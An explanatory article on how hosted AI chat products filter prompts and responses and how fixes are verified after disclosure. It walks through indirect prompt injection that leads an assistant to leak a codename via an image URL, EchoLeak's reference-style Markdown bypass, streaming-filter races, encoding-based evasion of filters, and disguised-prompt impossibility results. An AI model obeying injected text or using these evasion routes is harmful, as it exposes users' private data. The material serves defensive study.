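# Filtering in hosted AI chat products: how vendors sanitise prompts and responses, and how fixes are verified after disclosure

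## How a hosted chat product handles text, and how its flaws are reported

Hosted AI chat products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and Claude run a large language model on the vendor's servers and deliver its answers to a browser or an app. The model takes in text and predicts what text should follow. Ordinary software that the vendor builds around the model does everything else, such as fetching documents and displaying pictures, and most filtering happens there. An input filter checks or changes text before the model reads it. An output filter does the same to the model's response before the user's device displays it or a tool acts on it.

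Some filters are sanitisers, code that uses fixed rules to remove or neutralise parts of a text, such as hidden characters, links and HTML tags. Others are classifiers, trained models that score a text as allowed or disallowed. Both miss some of what they should catch. Outside researchers find many of these gaps and report them to the vendor, which then makes changes on servers that neither the researchers nor the customers can inspect.

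### One request, from the message to the screen

Suppose Ana's company has an unannounced product codenamed Heron. Ana asks her AI assistant to summarise an email from a stranger, and gets an accurate summary with a small picture under it. The picture is on a server the stranger controls, and its address ends in "heron", which the model took from another message in Ana's mailbox. The stranger's email contained text that led the model to write that address.

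Microsoft documents how two of its products handle such a request. For Copilot Chat, Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* lists five steps: the prompt, a web search for relevant material, the model, logging, and the response. An orchestrator, the program that passes text between steps, coordinates safety checks throughout. Unlike Copilot Chat, Microsoft 365 Copilot can open a mailbox by itself, and Microsoft describes a longer stage after the model for that product, in which it runs security and privacy reviews and generates commands. Other vendors may order the steps differently, but an assistant that reads mail has to do roughly the following.

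1. Ana's message reaches the vendor's server. An input filter can score it and refuse it, though a request for a summary gives no reason to.
2. The orchestrator retrieves the stranger's email and whatever else seems relevant. Microsoft calls this grounding, and Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and attachments as sources. The vendor can sanitise the retrieved text. It can also withhold documents that the user has no right to open, which does not help here, since Ana may read both messages. A check can come earlier still: in July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced scanning of email for prompt injection, with quarantine for the clearest cases.
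3. The orchestrator assembles the prompt by joining the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), Ana's request and the retrieved text. It can put marks around whatever came from outside. A tokeniser then cuts the whole into tokens, the numbered fragments that the model works on. The tokeniser runs on the server, so the vendor decides which tokens the sender's characters become, as Zhan, Song and colleagues point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026).
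4. The model processes the prompt and produces a response. The vendor can train it to give retrieved text less authority, but training shifts the odds and does not amount to a rule.
5. The response streams out a few words at a time. A filter that waits for the whole answer keeps the user waiting too, and one that works on fragments may pass the first half of something it would have stopped whole. A 2026 flaw called SearchLeak seems to have involved a race of this sort, going by the short account in trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*.
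6. The app turns the response into a formatted page. Assistants commonly write in Markdown, a light notation for headings, links and images, and when the page contains an image the browser fetches it at once. The vendor can delete the image first. It can also send a Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule that tells the browser which sites it may load images, fonts and scripts from.
7. Instead of an answer, the model may write a tool call, for instance a request to open a web page or send a message. The orchestrator carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, so that new outside text enters at step 3. The vendor can check the call, or ask Ana to approve it.

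### Prompt injection

Ana's case is an example of prompt injection, in which a model reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. The injection was indirect because the text arrived in an email and Ana did not type it. Injected text need not look unusual. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters as ways to hide an injection, but adds that a plain text file can carry one just as well. A sanitiser that strips hidden characters therefore removes one way to hide an injection but does not stop the model from following injected instructions.

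Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's value separately, so that the database engine never interprets the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because a language model has no separate place to put the value. It only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges.

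Vendors wrap each part of a prompt in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to give some tags priority over others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags count inside the model. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, on identical text under different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with everything under the user's tag, so the style of the passages determined how they registered. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion about who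 was speaking to 70% when they measured the most.

Zhan and colleagues found somewhat contrary evidence. They studied text in tool results that imitates the model's own markers, and compared encoding the same characters as the genuine control token with encoding them as ordinary fragments. The ordinary encoding cut attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families, but by only 8 points on the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, which still recognised the imitation from its wording. The markers therefore affect whether an attack succeeds, and a vendor gains something by handling them carefully, but they are one influence among several. Both sets of measurements come from models with public weights, and a hosted model may do better or worse.

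A more radical repair would change the model's architecture. An ordinary model gives a word the same initial representation whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the representation of data so that it differs from that of instructions from the start. This improved the separation of instructions from data even without dedicated safety training, but it does not guarantee separation as a parameterised query does. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers some attacks of this type on AI browsers, such as its ChatGPT Atlas, likely to persist.

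### Leaks through addresses, and the two jobs of filtering

A web address can carry a message as well as name a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends the whole address to the site, and that sites commonly log requested addresses. When Ana's browser requests a picture from the stranger's server, the word "heron" in the address ends up in the server's log. This is data exfiltration, the movement of private data to an outsider. It is also zero-click, because Ana only used the product normally.

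Roman Samoilenko described a way to leak data from ChatGPT through images in April 2023, as Willison noted in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023). *Trust No AI* (2024), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, lists eleven products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Discord in which he had found and reported the same weakness. Links can also leak data, but normally someone has to click them. When programs like Slack and Teams automatically fetch a linked page to show a preview, no click is needed. A tool that can write to a public place can leak data directly. Microsoft also counts covert channels as a way to leak data, such as when an observer learns a single bit from whether the assistant used a tool.

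Vendors filter text for two purposes. One is to stop disallowed content, such as abuse or instructions for a weapon. This requires judging what the text means, usually with a classifier, and a classifier would not flag the polite summary and the name of a bird in Ana's answer. The other purpose is to stop text from causing an action, which in Ana's case is the loading of an image. A filter for this purpose can ignore what the answer means, but it must check where the address points and whether the app should contact that server at all.

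Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it lowers the odds of an attack, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack fails. Classifiers are probabilistic. A ban on images from unlisted servers can be deterministic, but only if it covers every route, which is hard to do. For example, a content security policy (CSP) restricts what the browser loads but not what the vendor's own server fetches during a tool call. An allow-list, which is a list of the only permitted destinations or inputs, also depends on how the listed sites behave, and OpenAI points out that a trusted site may forward the request somewhere else.

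Even so, the outbound channel is the better place for a firm barrier. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A filter at the source has to recognise manipulation in ordinary prose, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company reports that such filters do not usually catch well-developed attacks. The blogger Simon Willison lists three ingredients of an attack, namely private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside, and considers the channel generally the easiest to remove. Ana wants her assistant to read both her mailbox and the stranger's email, but she would not miss the picture.

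### From report to retest

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. The *CERT Guide to CVD* describes it as a process of gathering information from finders, sharing it among those concerned and finally telling the public. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated such cases since 1988. For Ana's picture, the process would go as follows.

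A researcher who notices the leak reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor then triages the report by trying to reproduce the flaw and deciding how urgent it is. An attack on a language model may work only some of the time, so reproducing it means measuring how often it succeeds. OpenAI mentions an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing. The vendor also has to decide whether the behaviour counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft uses the term only for injections with a security impact, so an email that leaks a codename would qualify, but one that only skews a summary might not. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique is not normally a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective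 or its implementation has a specific flaw. Getting one sentence past a classifier may therefore not qualify for a public record.

If the vendor accepts the report, it prepares a fix. A narrow fix would block only the stranger's server. A better one would also cover variants, which are other inputs or routes that reach the same weakness, such as a link in place of the picture. The vendor then notifies the researcher, who ideally tries the attack again. The table of roles in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists "confirms fix" as the reporter's role during remediation, before the public learns of the flaw.

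Publication follows, usually as a vendor advisory, an article by the researcher, or both. The advisory may include a CVE (a public identifier for one flaw) and a CVSS score, which rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. CERT/CC warns that the phases can occur out of order or repeat within one case.

A retest repeats the reported attack, and variants of it, after the vendor has declared the flaw fixed. CERT/CC has no separate phase for retesting after publication. This omission does little harm for installed software, because a fixed version does not change. But a hosted product keeps changing, and a later change can bring the flaw back (a regression), so a researcher's confirmation of a fix holds only for the day of the test.

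### Fixes without a version number

When a vendor fixes installed software, it releases a new version and names it in the advisory. Anyone can then compare the code of the old and new versions and run the attack on both. A server-side fix is a change the vendor makes on its own servers, so customers neither install it nor see it. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes the advantages of this approach: the fix reaches every user at once, usually requires no action from customers and doesn't have to wait for the monthly update day. But the old version disappears as soon as the fix is made, and outsiders can't look up a version number for the new one or read its code.

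Outsiders can only observe how the product behaves. Microsoft has written of Copilot that in multiple cases "previously reported behaviors could no longer be reproduced", and an outside tester could hardly claim more than that. If Ana's picture stops appearing, the vendor may have sanitised the email, retrained the model, deleted images from answers or tightened its CSP. Each of those changes leaves different variants of the attack possible. The picture may also have failed to appear by chance.

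In December 2023, OpenAI added a URL check to ChatGPT without explaining how it worked. Rehberger tested it from outside and suggested that it might use Bing's search index. OpenAI's early 2026 paper on its current safeguards showed that the index was the company's own, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He had also found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked the check, which testing the website would not have revealed.

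Cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act, according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024). In it, the company committed to issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers need not act. It has since done so for several Azure flaws, and The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* notes that researchers had long complained about the earlier silence. The CVE Program's rules, in force since August 25, 2026, forbid the organisations that assign CVEs from basing that decision solely on the type of technology, and name cloud and AI as examples. The rules also recommend that a record identify the fixed versions, and require the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" where every known affected product exists only on the vendor's servers. For such a product, a date is probably the most useful substitute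 for a version, and outsiders have to trust the vendor that it is correct.

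## What vendors say they filter, and at which point

Vendors write most of their documentation on filtering for developers and administrators, so they often describe the filters in their chat products in less detail. Microsoft gives far more detail about Azure, its cloud platform for building applications around hosted models, than about Copilot. OpenAI and Anthropic explain what a developer's program receives when a filter stops a response, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) does the same for Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. Google describes the Gemini chat product itself, but more briefly. Microsoft says it also uses internally several of the techniques it offers to customers, but this does not establish that any given Copilot chat has the same filters at the same settings.

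The table lists the main types of filter in roughly the order in which text meets them.

| Filter | What it takes in | What determines a match | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character normalisation | Text on its way to the model | Fixed rules | Deletes or replaces characters | Damage to text that needs invisible characters |
| Injection classifier | User's message, emails, files, tool results | A trained model | Blocks the request, leaves an item out, or only logs it | Delay, wrongly blocked text |
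| Marking of untrusted text | Everything from outside | Nothing: it applies to all such text | Encloses or rewrites the text | Longer prompts |
| Content classifier | Prompts and responses | A trained model | Blocks or cuts off | Delay, wrongly blocked text |
| Exact-string block | Prompts and responses | A list of words or patterns | Blocks or cuts off | Innocent uses of the same string |
| Link redaction | Responses | Type or reputation of the address | Replaces the link, or warns | Loss of useful links |
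| HTML sanitising | The formatted response | A list of permitted tags | Deletes the rest | Loss of formatting |
| Image proxy | Image addresses | Fixed rules | The vendor's server fetches the image | An extra request |
| CSP | The browser's requests | A list of permitted sites | The browser refuses to load | Missing pictures |

### Before text reaches the assistant

Computers can store what looks like the same word in several ways. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, contains near-identical versions of many letters and some invisible characters. Normalisation converts the variants to one form, and a sanitiser can also strip the invisible characters, so that later filters check text in a consistent form. This takes almost no time, but it can damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart, and many emoji are simpler emoji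 joined by an invisible character.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists the company's defences for Gemini but does not mention normalisation. Microsoft's overview of security in Microsoft 365 Copilot does not mention it either. Either company may well do it without saying so, and outsiders can find out only by testing.

Microsoft does document the mail scan it announced in July 2026. The scan is part of Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's mail security product, and runs before an email is delivered. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the product treats a detected prompt injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines the message, so Copilot never reads it. Microsoft turned the scan on by default for customers with the more expensive Plan 2 licence, first as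 a preview, with general release due in early September. Wrongly quarantining a message is worse than wrongly refusing to summarise it, because the recipient may not learn that it was sent.

The licence matters because Copilot can also read shared mailboxes, such as a sales address that several employees monitor. Office 365 for IT Pros concludes that a company should license every shared mailbox that receives outside mail. Microsoft also offers a blunter alternative, a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from using external email in its answers. The rule doesn't depend on judging a message's content, and it covers mail that arrived before the company adopted it. But it would also stop Copilot from summarising the stranger's email for Ana.

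### Injection classifiers

Microsoft offers an injection classifier on Azure called Prompt Shields. Microsoft's documentation describes two parts. The first checks the user's message for attempts to get around the system's rules. The second looks for instructions inside documents, emails and web pages, and developers can run it on both user input and tool output. Microsoft trained the classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it.

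Microsoft's documentation lists ten classes of document attack, including fraud, malware, information gathering and encoded text. One example is a sentence that asks for a post on the company blog announcing a security breach. A manager could legitimately send a colleague the same sentence. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and where it appeared, so a classifier that relies mainly on the words is likely to miss some attacks and flag some legitimate text.

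For each request, Prompt Shields reports whether it detected an attack and whether it blocked one. These can differ because developers choose whether to block detected attacks or only record them. Microsoft suggests that developers who get too many false alarms switch from blocking to recording, or exempt trusted sources from the document scan. Both changes weaken the filter. For instance, a company wiki may seem trustworthy, but one careless editor can make it unsafe. The check on user messages is on by default, according to Microsoft's list of Azure filters.

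Microsoft 365 Copilot has classifiers for indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). Nakibly (2025) writes in *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* that Copilot blocks a user's message if a classifier flags it as malicious. If the classifier flags text in retrieved material, Copilot ignores the instructions in that text. Nakibly does not explain whether Copilot deletes the flagged passage or only tells the model to disregard it. Deletion would prevent the passage from influencing the model, whereas a model told to disregard it could still follow the attacker's instructions.

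Administrators have been able to search a log of these classifier results since October 2025. As Nakibly describes it, the log covers indirect injections from SharePoint files (documents in Microsoft's shared storage) and includes a reference to the file. An injection that arrived by email would apparently not appear in it.

Google's classifiers examine the emails and files that Gemini retrieves to answer a request. If all the items contain malicious instructions, Gemini gives no response. If only some do, it filters those out and answers from the rest. Google also displays a notice with a link to an explanation when one of its defences has acted. *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* warns that the app may block suspicious inputs. The notice matters more when Gemini leaves out some items than when it refuses the whole request, because without it,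 a user whose harmless email set off the classifier would not know that their summary was incomplete.

New attacks make any such classifier out of date. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes how Google's staff respond by reproducing each newly reported attack, cataloguing it and generating variants with a tool called Simula. They train the classifiers on some variants and test them on others. This is a sound way to cover rewordings of a known attack, but it doesn't show how well the classifiers handle an attack unlike any in the catalogue.

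### Marking text from outside

Some defences apply to all outside text and so do not depend on spotting the bad parts. Microsoft's version is Spotlighting, which changes the retrieved text so that the model can more easily tell it from the user's request, and adds an instruction not to obey anything in it. Microsoft describes three modes:

- Delimiting puts a randomised marker before and after the text.
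- Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between all the words.
- Encoding converts the text into another notation, such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like an ordinary request.

Microsoft offers the encoding mode on Azure as a preview and leaves it off by default. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so an English email of 3,000 characters becomes one of 4,000. The number of tokens, which determines the price, probably grows by more than a third, because tokenisers represent common English words compactly. A long document may no longer fit into the model's input. Microsoft also warns that the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer, which can confuse users who didn't ask about it.

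Google's equivalent, which it calls security thought reinforcement, surrounds the content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content. Neither method singles out particular emails, so neither can wrongly block a harmless one. But both rely on the model to act on the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its tags, which is a reason not to expect too much from delimiters.

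### Classifiers for disallowed content

Content classifiers look for subjects that the vendor or the customer does not want in the conversation, whereas the filters described so far look for instructions. They usually check both the prompt and the response. Microsoft says that Azure does this with an ensemble of classification models. The main categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and customers can set separate severity thresholds for prompts and responses, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off altogether.

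In February 2026, a customer working with a forensic engineering firm complained that the violence filter cut off the firm's assistant when staff asked about forklift accidents (JDA, 2026, *Azure AI Foundry Agent*). The assistant searched the firm's own case files, which described injuries in the same words as court records and insurance claims. The classifier may have scored the text correctly and still produced the wrong result for an engineer.

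In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an employer can let staff such as investigators, lawyers and content moderators switch off harmful content protection, which then stays off until they start a new conversation. Microsoft does not let anyone switch off the defence against prompt injection in the same way. This makes sense because an investigator may have good reason to read a violent document, but rarely has reason to let Copilot follow instructions in it.

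Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude's responses as they stream out. When one fires, the developer's program receives a normal reply with "refusal" given as the reason for stopping. *Claude API*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation, lists among the categories cyberattacks, biology, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and work on competing models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. According to the notes, harmless work in these areas can also trigger the classifiers. A developer can then send the request to a different Claude model, so a false alarm results only in a delay and a second bill.

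### Exact-string blocks

An exact-string block compares text with a list and acts on any match. Microsoft says Azure customers can write their own lists of terms or regular expressions, which are patterns that can each match many strings. Google uses regular expressions for emergencies. Retraining a classifier takes time, but Gavish explains that staff can quickly add a pattern for a new attack to a central policy engine, which also holds the rules for links and tool calls.

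Lidzborski (2026), a colleague at Google, is sceptical of filtering prompts reactively. In the conference talk *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed*, Lidzborski argued that defenders cannot win by chasing one attack after another, and recommended building the limits into the surrounding software. The two positions are compatible if the pattern is a stopgap. A vendor that treats the pattern as the fix has a problem, because an attacker can reword the text to avoid a match.

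The best-known exact-string block in a chat product applied to personal names. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer. It would begin a reply, stop at the name and display an error message. The same happened with a handful of other names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, who had both publicly objected to false claims about them in ChatGPT's answers. Users could still get the names through OpenAI's interface for developers, so the block was probably in the software around the model rather than in the model itself.

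OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and within days ChatGPT could write it again. The other names stayed blocked at the time. OpenAI did not publish the list of blocked names or the rule for adding one, and it is unclear which remain blocked in 2026.

Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it, which may be thousands of people, while a slight misspelling may get past the block. A block that ends the whole reply also lets outsiders interfere. Anyone who put one of the blocked names on a web page could keep ChatGPT from summarising that page, and the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that a name inside a picture could also interrupt a conversation.

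### Checking an answer while it streams

ChatGPT stopped mid-sentence because chat products display an answer while the model is still producing it. The vendor or developer must choose how much of the answer to check before showing any of it.

By default, Azure and Bedrock both hold back responses a piece at a time for filtering. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure runs its filters on each piece and releases it only if it passes, so the user gets the text in bursts. Azure's asynchronous mode sends each token immediately and runs the filters in the background. Microsoft guarantees a stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. It recommends the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal tools and writing assistants.

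In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts to recite them. The filter for copyrighted text eventually stops the response and flags characters 65 to 1,056, but the program has already received them, so the developer has to write code to remove them from the screen. Text that Azure flags only after sending it may also fall outside Microsoft's promise to defend customers in copyright suits.

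Bedrock offers a similar choice. Its asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, presumably because masking has to change the text before it goes out. For the slower mode, *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, AWS advice reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, suggests scanning generated code less often or only scanning the high-risk parts.

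OpenAI's guardrails for developers are stricter by default and hold back the complete answer until all checks on it have finished. If the developer turns on streaming, the checks run while the answer is being displayed, and OpenAI warns that disallowed text "may briefly appear". The sample refusal in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also includes some text generated before the classifier acted. Anthropic charges for that text, and Microsoft also charges for tokens that Azure's model generated before a filter stopped it.

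Filtering a response in pieces also creates a problem when a blocked phrase is split between two of them. Suppose Ana's company puts the phrase "Project Heron" on a blocklist, and the model writes "The team will unveil Project Heron in May." If the sentence reaches the filter in two pieces, split just after "Project", what Ana sees depends on how the filter handles the break.

| Arrangement | What the filter compares with the list | What Ana sees |
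|---|---|---|
| Check each piece alone | "The team will unveil Project", then "Heron in May." | The whole sentence, because neither piece contains the phrase |
| Display first, then check each piece together with the one before | The whole sentence, once it is on the screen | The whole sentence, until the app removes it |
| Check first, each piece together with the one before | The first piece, then the whole sentence | "The team will unveil Project" |
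| Check first, and also hold back the last 12 characters | The first piece, then the held characters and the second piece | "The team will un" |

A 12-character buffer is the right size because "Project Heron" has 13 characters. If the phrase is incomplete when a piece ends, at most 12 of its characters have arrived, and the buffer holds them all. In general, if the longest entry on a blocklist has *L* characters, a buffer of *L* − 1 is enough. The buffer delays the text by only a couple of words, and the filter releases the held text when the answer ends.

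The second and third arrangements correspond to settings in NVIDIA's software for adding filters to a model. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes how the software keeps the last tokens of each piece and checks them again with the next one. By default, the software displays new text before checking it. For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, roughly half a sentence. A larger interval means fewer checks and larger pieces.

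With a classifier, there is no fixed number of characters after which the earlier text is safe to release, because the last sentence can make a harmless paragraph objectionable. A longer buffer makes a correct decision more likely, but the classifier sees the full text only if the filter waits for the complete answer.

Removing an offensive sentence after it appears may be tolerable, but removing an image that late does not prevent a leak, because the browser has already sent the request for it. A race between display and filtering, such as the one SearchLeak seems to have involved, can therefore be a security flaw.

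### Links, pictures and actions

The last group of filters limits where an answer can send data. Google checks links in Gemini's answers against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with "suspicious link removed". Tenable, a security company that researched flaws in Gemini, observed from outside Google that the assistant also redirected links to a google.com address and cut some suspicious answers short.

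Microsoft says it blocks certain untrusted links in Copilot's answers, and users have seen a notice in place of an ordinary link they wanted. Microsoft has also added SafeLinks to Copilot Chat. This feature checks a link when the user clicks it and warns them if the site looks risky, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat gets SafeLinks for better user safety*.

Checking a site's reputation works well against known phishing pages. It works less well against a leak, because the stranger in Ana's case could use a new server that has no reputation yet. So for links that ChatGPT opens automatically, OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public.

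Images need stricter treatment because they load without a click. After the app converts the model's Markdown to HTML, a sanitiser can delete every tag that is not on a list of permitted ones. This takes little time, but it works only if the sanitiser interprets the text in the same way as the program that displays it. Gemini's sanitiser blocks images with external addresses. Google concluded that EchoLeak, a zero-click flaw that Aim Security disclosed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, did not apply to Gemini.

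An image proxy is a milder measure. The vendor's server fetches the picture and passes it on, which hides the user's network address from the site. But the request still contains the picture's full address, so the word "heron" would reach the stranger's log. A proxy prevents leaks only if it also restricts which addresses it will fetch.

A CSP has the browser enforce the restriction. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the Copilot flaw, places it last among Copilot's defences, after the XPIA classifier and the redaction of links. Outsiders can inspect a CSP much more easily than the other filters, because the server has to send it to every browser that opens the page. Anyone, including an attacker, can read the list of permitted sites and look for one that forwards requests elsewhere.

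Vendors ask the user to confirm some actions before the model takes them. Gemini may require confirmation before it deletes a calendar event, and Microsoft requires the user to start or approve actions that could alter or transmit content, such as sending an email. Google's policy engine also limits which tools the assistant may use in sequence. Confirmation can be effective, but it takes up the user's attention, and OpenAI notes that people who see too many link warnings learn to click through them.

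### Missing error rates and patchy coverage

Hardly any of these documents report how often the filters work. Google's post on Gemini says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure is for Gmail's older mail filters, not the new injection classifiers. Gavish reports that Google runs the same simulated attacks with and without each defence, which is a good way to measure its effect, but gives no results. The only percentage in Gavish's post is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data.

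Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists false positives, added delay and complexity as drawbacks of its approach, but gives no figures for any of them. Microsoft hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot and says it resolved the findings. It directs customers to a separate portal for the report. Vendors have some reason to keep their exact thresholds secret, since attackers could tune their text to stay just below them, but that is a weaker reason for withholding an overall error rate.

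It is also hard to tell which products and features each filter covers, and the exceptions are scattered over many pages. Azure's content filters do not apply to audio models such as Whisper, the switch for harmful content in Copilot Chat does not affect images, and Spotlighting works only through one of Azure's programming interfaces. Windows Report is unusually specific about SafeLinks, listing the desktop, the web and several mobile apps. Microsoft's documents have no comparable list from which Ana could tell whether the injection classifier, the link redaction and the image restrictions all apply when she opens Copilot in Outlook on her phone.

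## What theory and controlled tests show about filters that read text

Vendors publish few error rates, so the best evidence on how well text filters can work comes from mathematics and from tests on systems that researchers control. Mathematical results limit what any filter can do if it has to judge what a text means. The results are more encouraging for filters that only check where a request is going, and a small experiment from February 2026 is consistent with this.

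### One meaning in many encodings

A pattern matches only certain strings of characters, but the same meaning can be written in any number of ways. A blocklist that contains "Project Heron" will miss the name if it is translated into French, reversed, or encoded in base64. Ana's company can add those versions to the list, but each new entry will catch only the version it spells out.

Suppose the model writes in a code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. "Heron" has five different letters, so it can turn into any of 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 7,893,600 strings, including "bread" and "house". To block every disguised form of this one word, a filter would have to block every string of five different letters. Normalisation helps only with the variants its designers thought of.

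Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) generalise this in *LLM Censorship*. They define censorship as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text such as a refusal. The rule for membership may be syntactic (based on the characters) or semantic (based on the content). They require semantic rules that forbid a text to also forbid any reversible encoding of it that the recipient can decode.

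The proof is short. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter cannot determine whether the user has that code, so it must block the permitted text too. The same is true of every other permitted text, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

Under this very demanding standard, "house" is a leak if the user might have agreed on a code with the model. The argument assumes that the model can carry out whatever encoding the user asks for. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes, though a model with a code interpreter makes fewer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later measured how much such disguises reduce a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but it scored 49%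 and 32.3% under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. An attacker who wants expert help therefore loses much of the model's ability, but one who only wants a codename probably loses very little, because encoding a single word is easy.

Glukhov and colleagues make two further arguments. The first concerns filters that must judge what a piece of code would do. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The paper admits that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the problem is hard on real computers too. The second argument is that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them outside the chat, so that no single response breaks a rule.

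The paper allows one exception, restricting the model to a set of pre-approved outputs. This is safe but results in a poor chatbot. The chatbot loses far less usefulness if the restriction applies only to the addresses from which the app loads images.

### Two programs that read one text differently

A filter with a sound rule can still fail if the next program parses the text differently. In Markdown, for example, a writer can put an image's address directly beside its description, or put a label there and give the address elsewhere in the document. A sanitiser that recognises only the direct form misses an image written the second way, but the app that displays the answer recognises both forms and loads the picture. According to trackr.live, EchoLeak used this second form, called reference-style Markdown, as its channel.

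Redirects on trusted sites create a similar gap. OpenAI notes that a check may cover only the first domain, while the program that fetches the page follows the redirect to its final destination.

Each program can be correct by its own specification, so a vendor that tests them separately may never notice the gap. The usual remedy is to check the text later, in the form that the next program will use. Once the app has converted an answer to HTML, both kinds of Markdown image have the same image tag, so one rule covers them. For redirects, the vendor has to check each new address before following it. A gap of this sort is an ordinary bug that a vendor can close completely, unlike the ambiguity of meaning. It can reopen if someone adds a new format to the display program without updating the sanitiser.

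### Filters with less computing power than the model

A vendor wants its filter to use much less computation than the model, because the filter runs on every message. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that an outsider can exploit this difference in some models by quickly writing disguised prompts. The model decodes and obeys these prompts, but no filter much faster than the model can distinguish them from innocent ones.

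The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which lock a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the version that Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996, the sender picks two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and chooses a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The key to the message is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means: square *r*, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, and do this *t* times in all. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip steps, or spread them over many processors, without knowing *p* and *q*. The sender does know them and can take a shortcut, by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

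For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that *n* = 77. The solver has to square ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender works out that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and that 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, the solver might need a billion squarings while the sender needs a few thousand multiplications.

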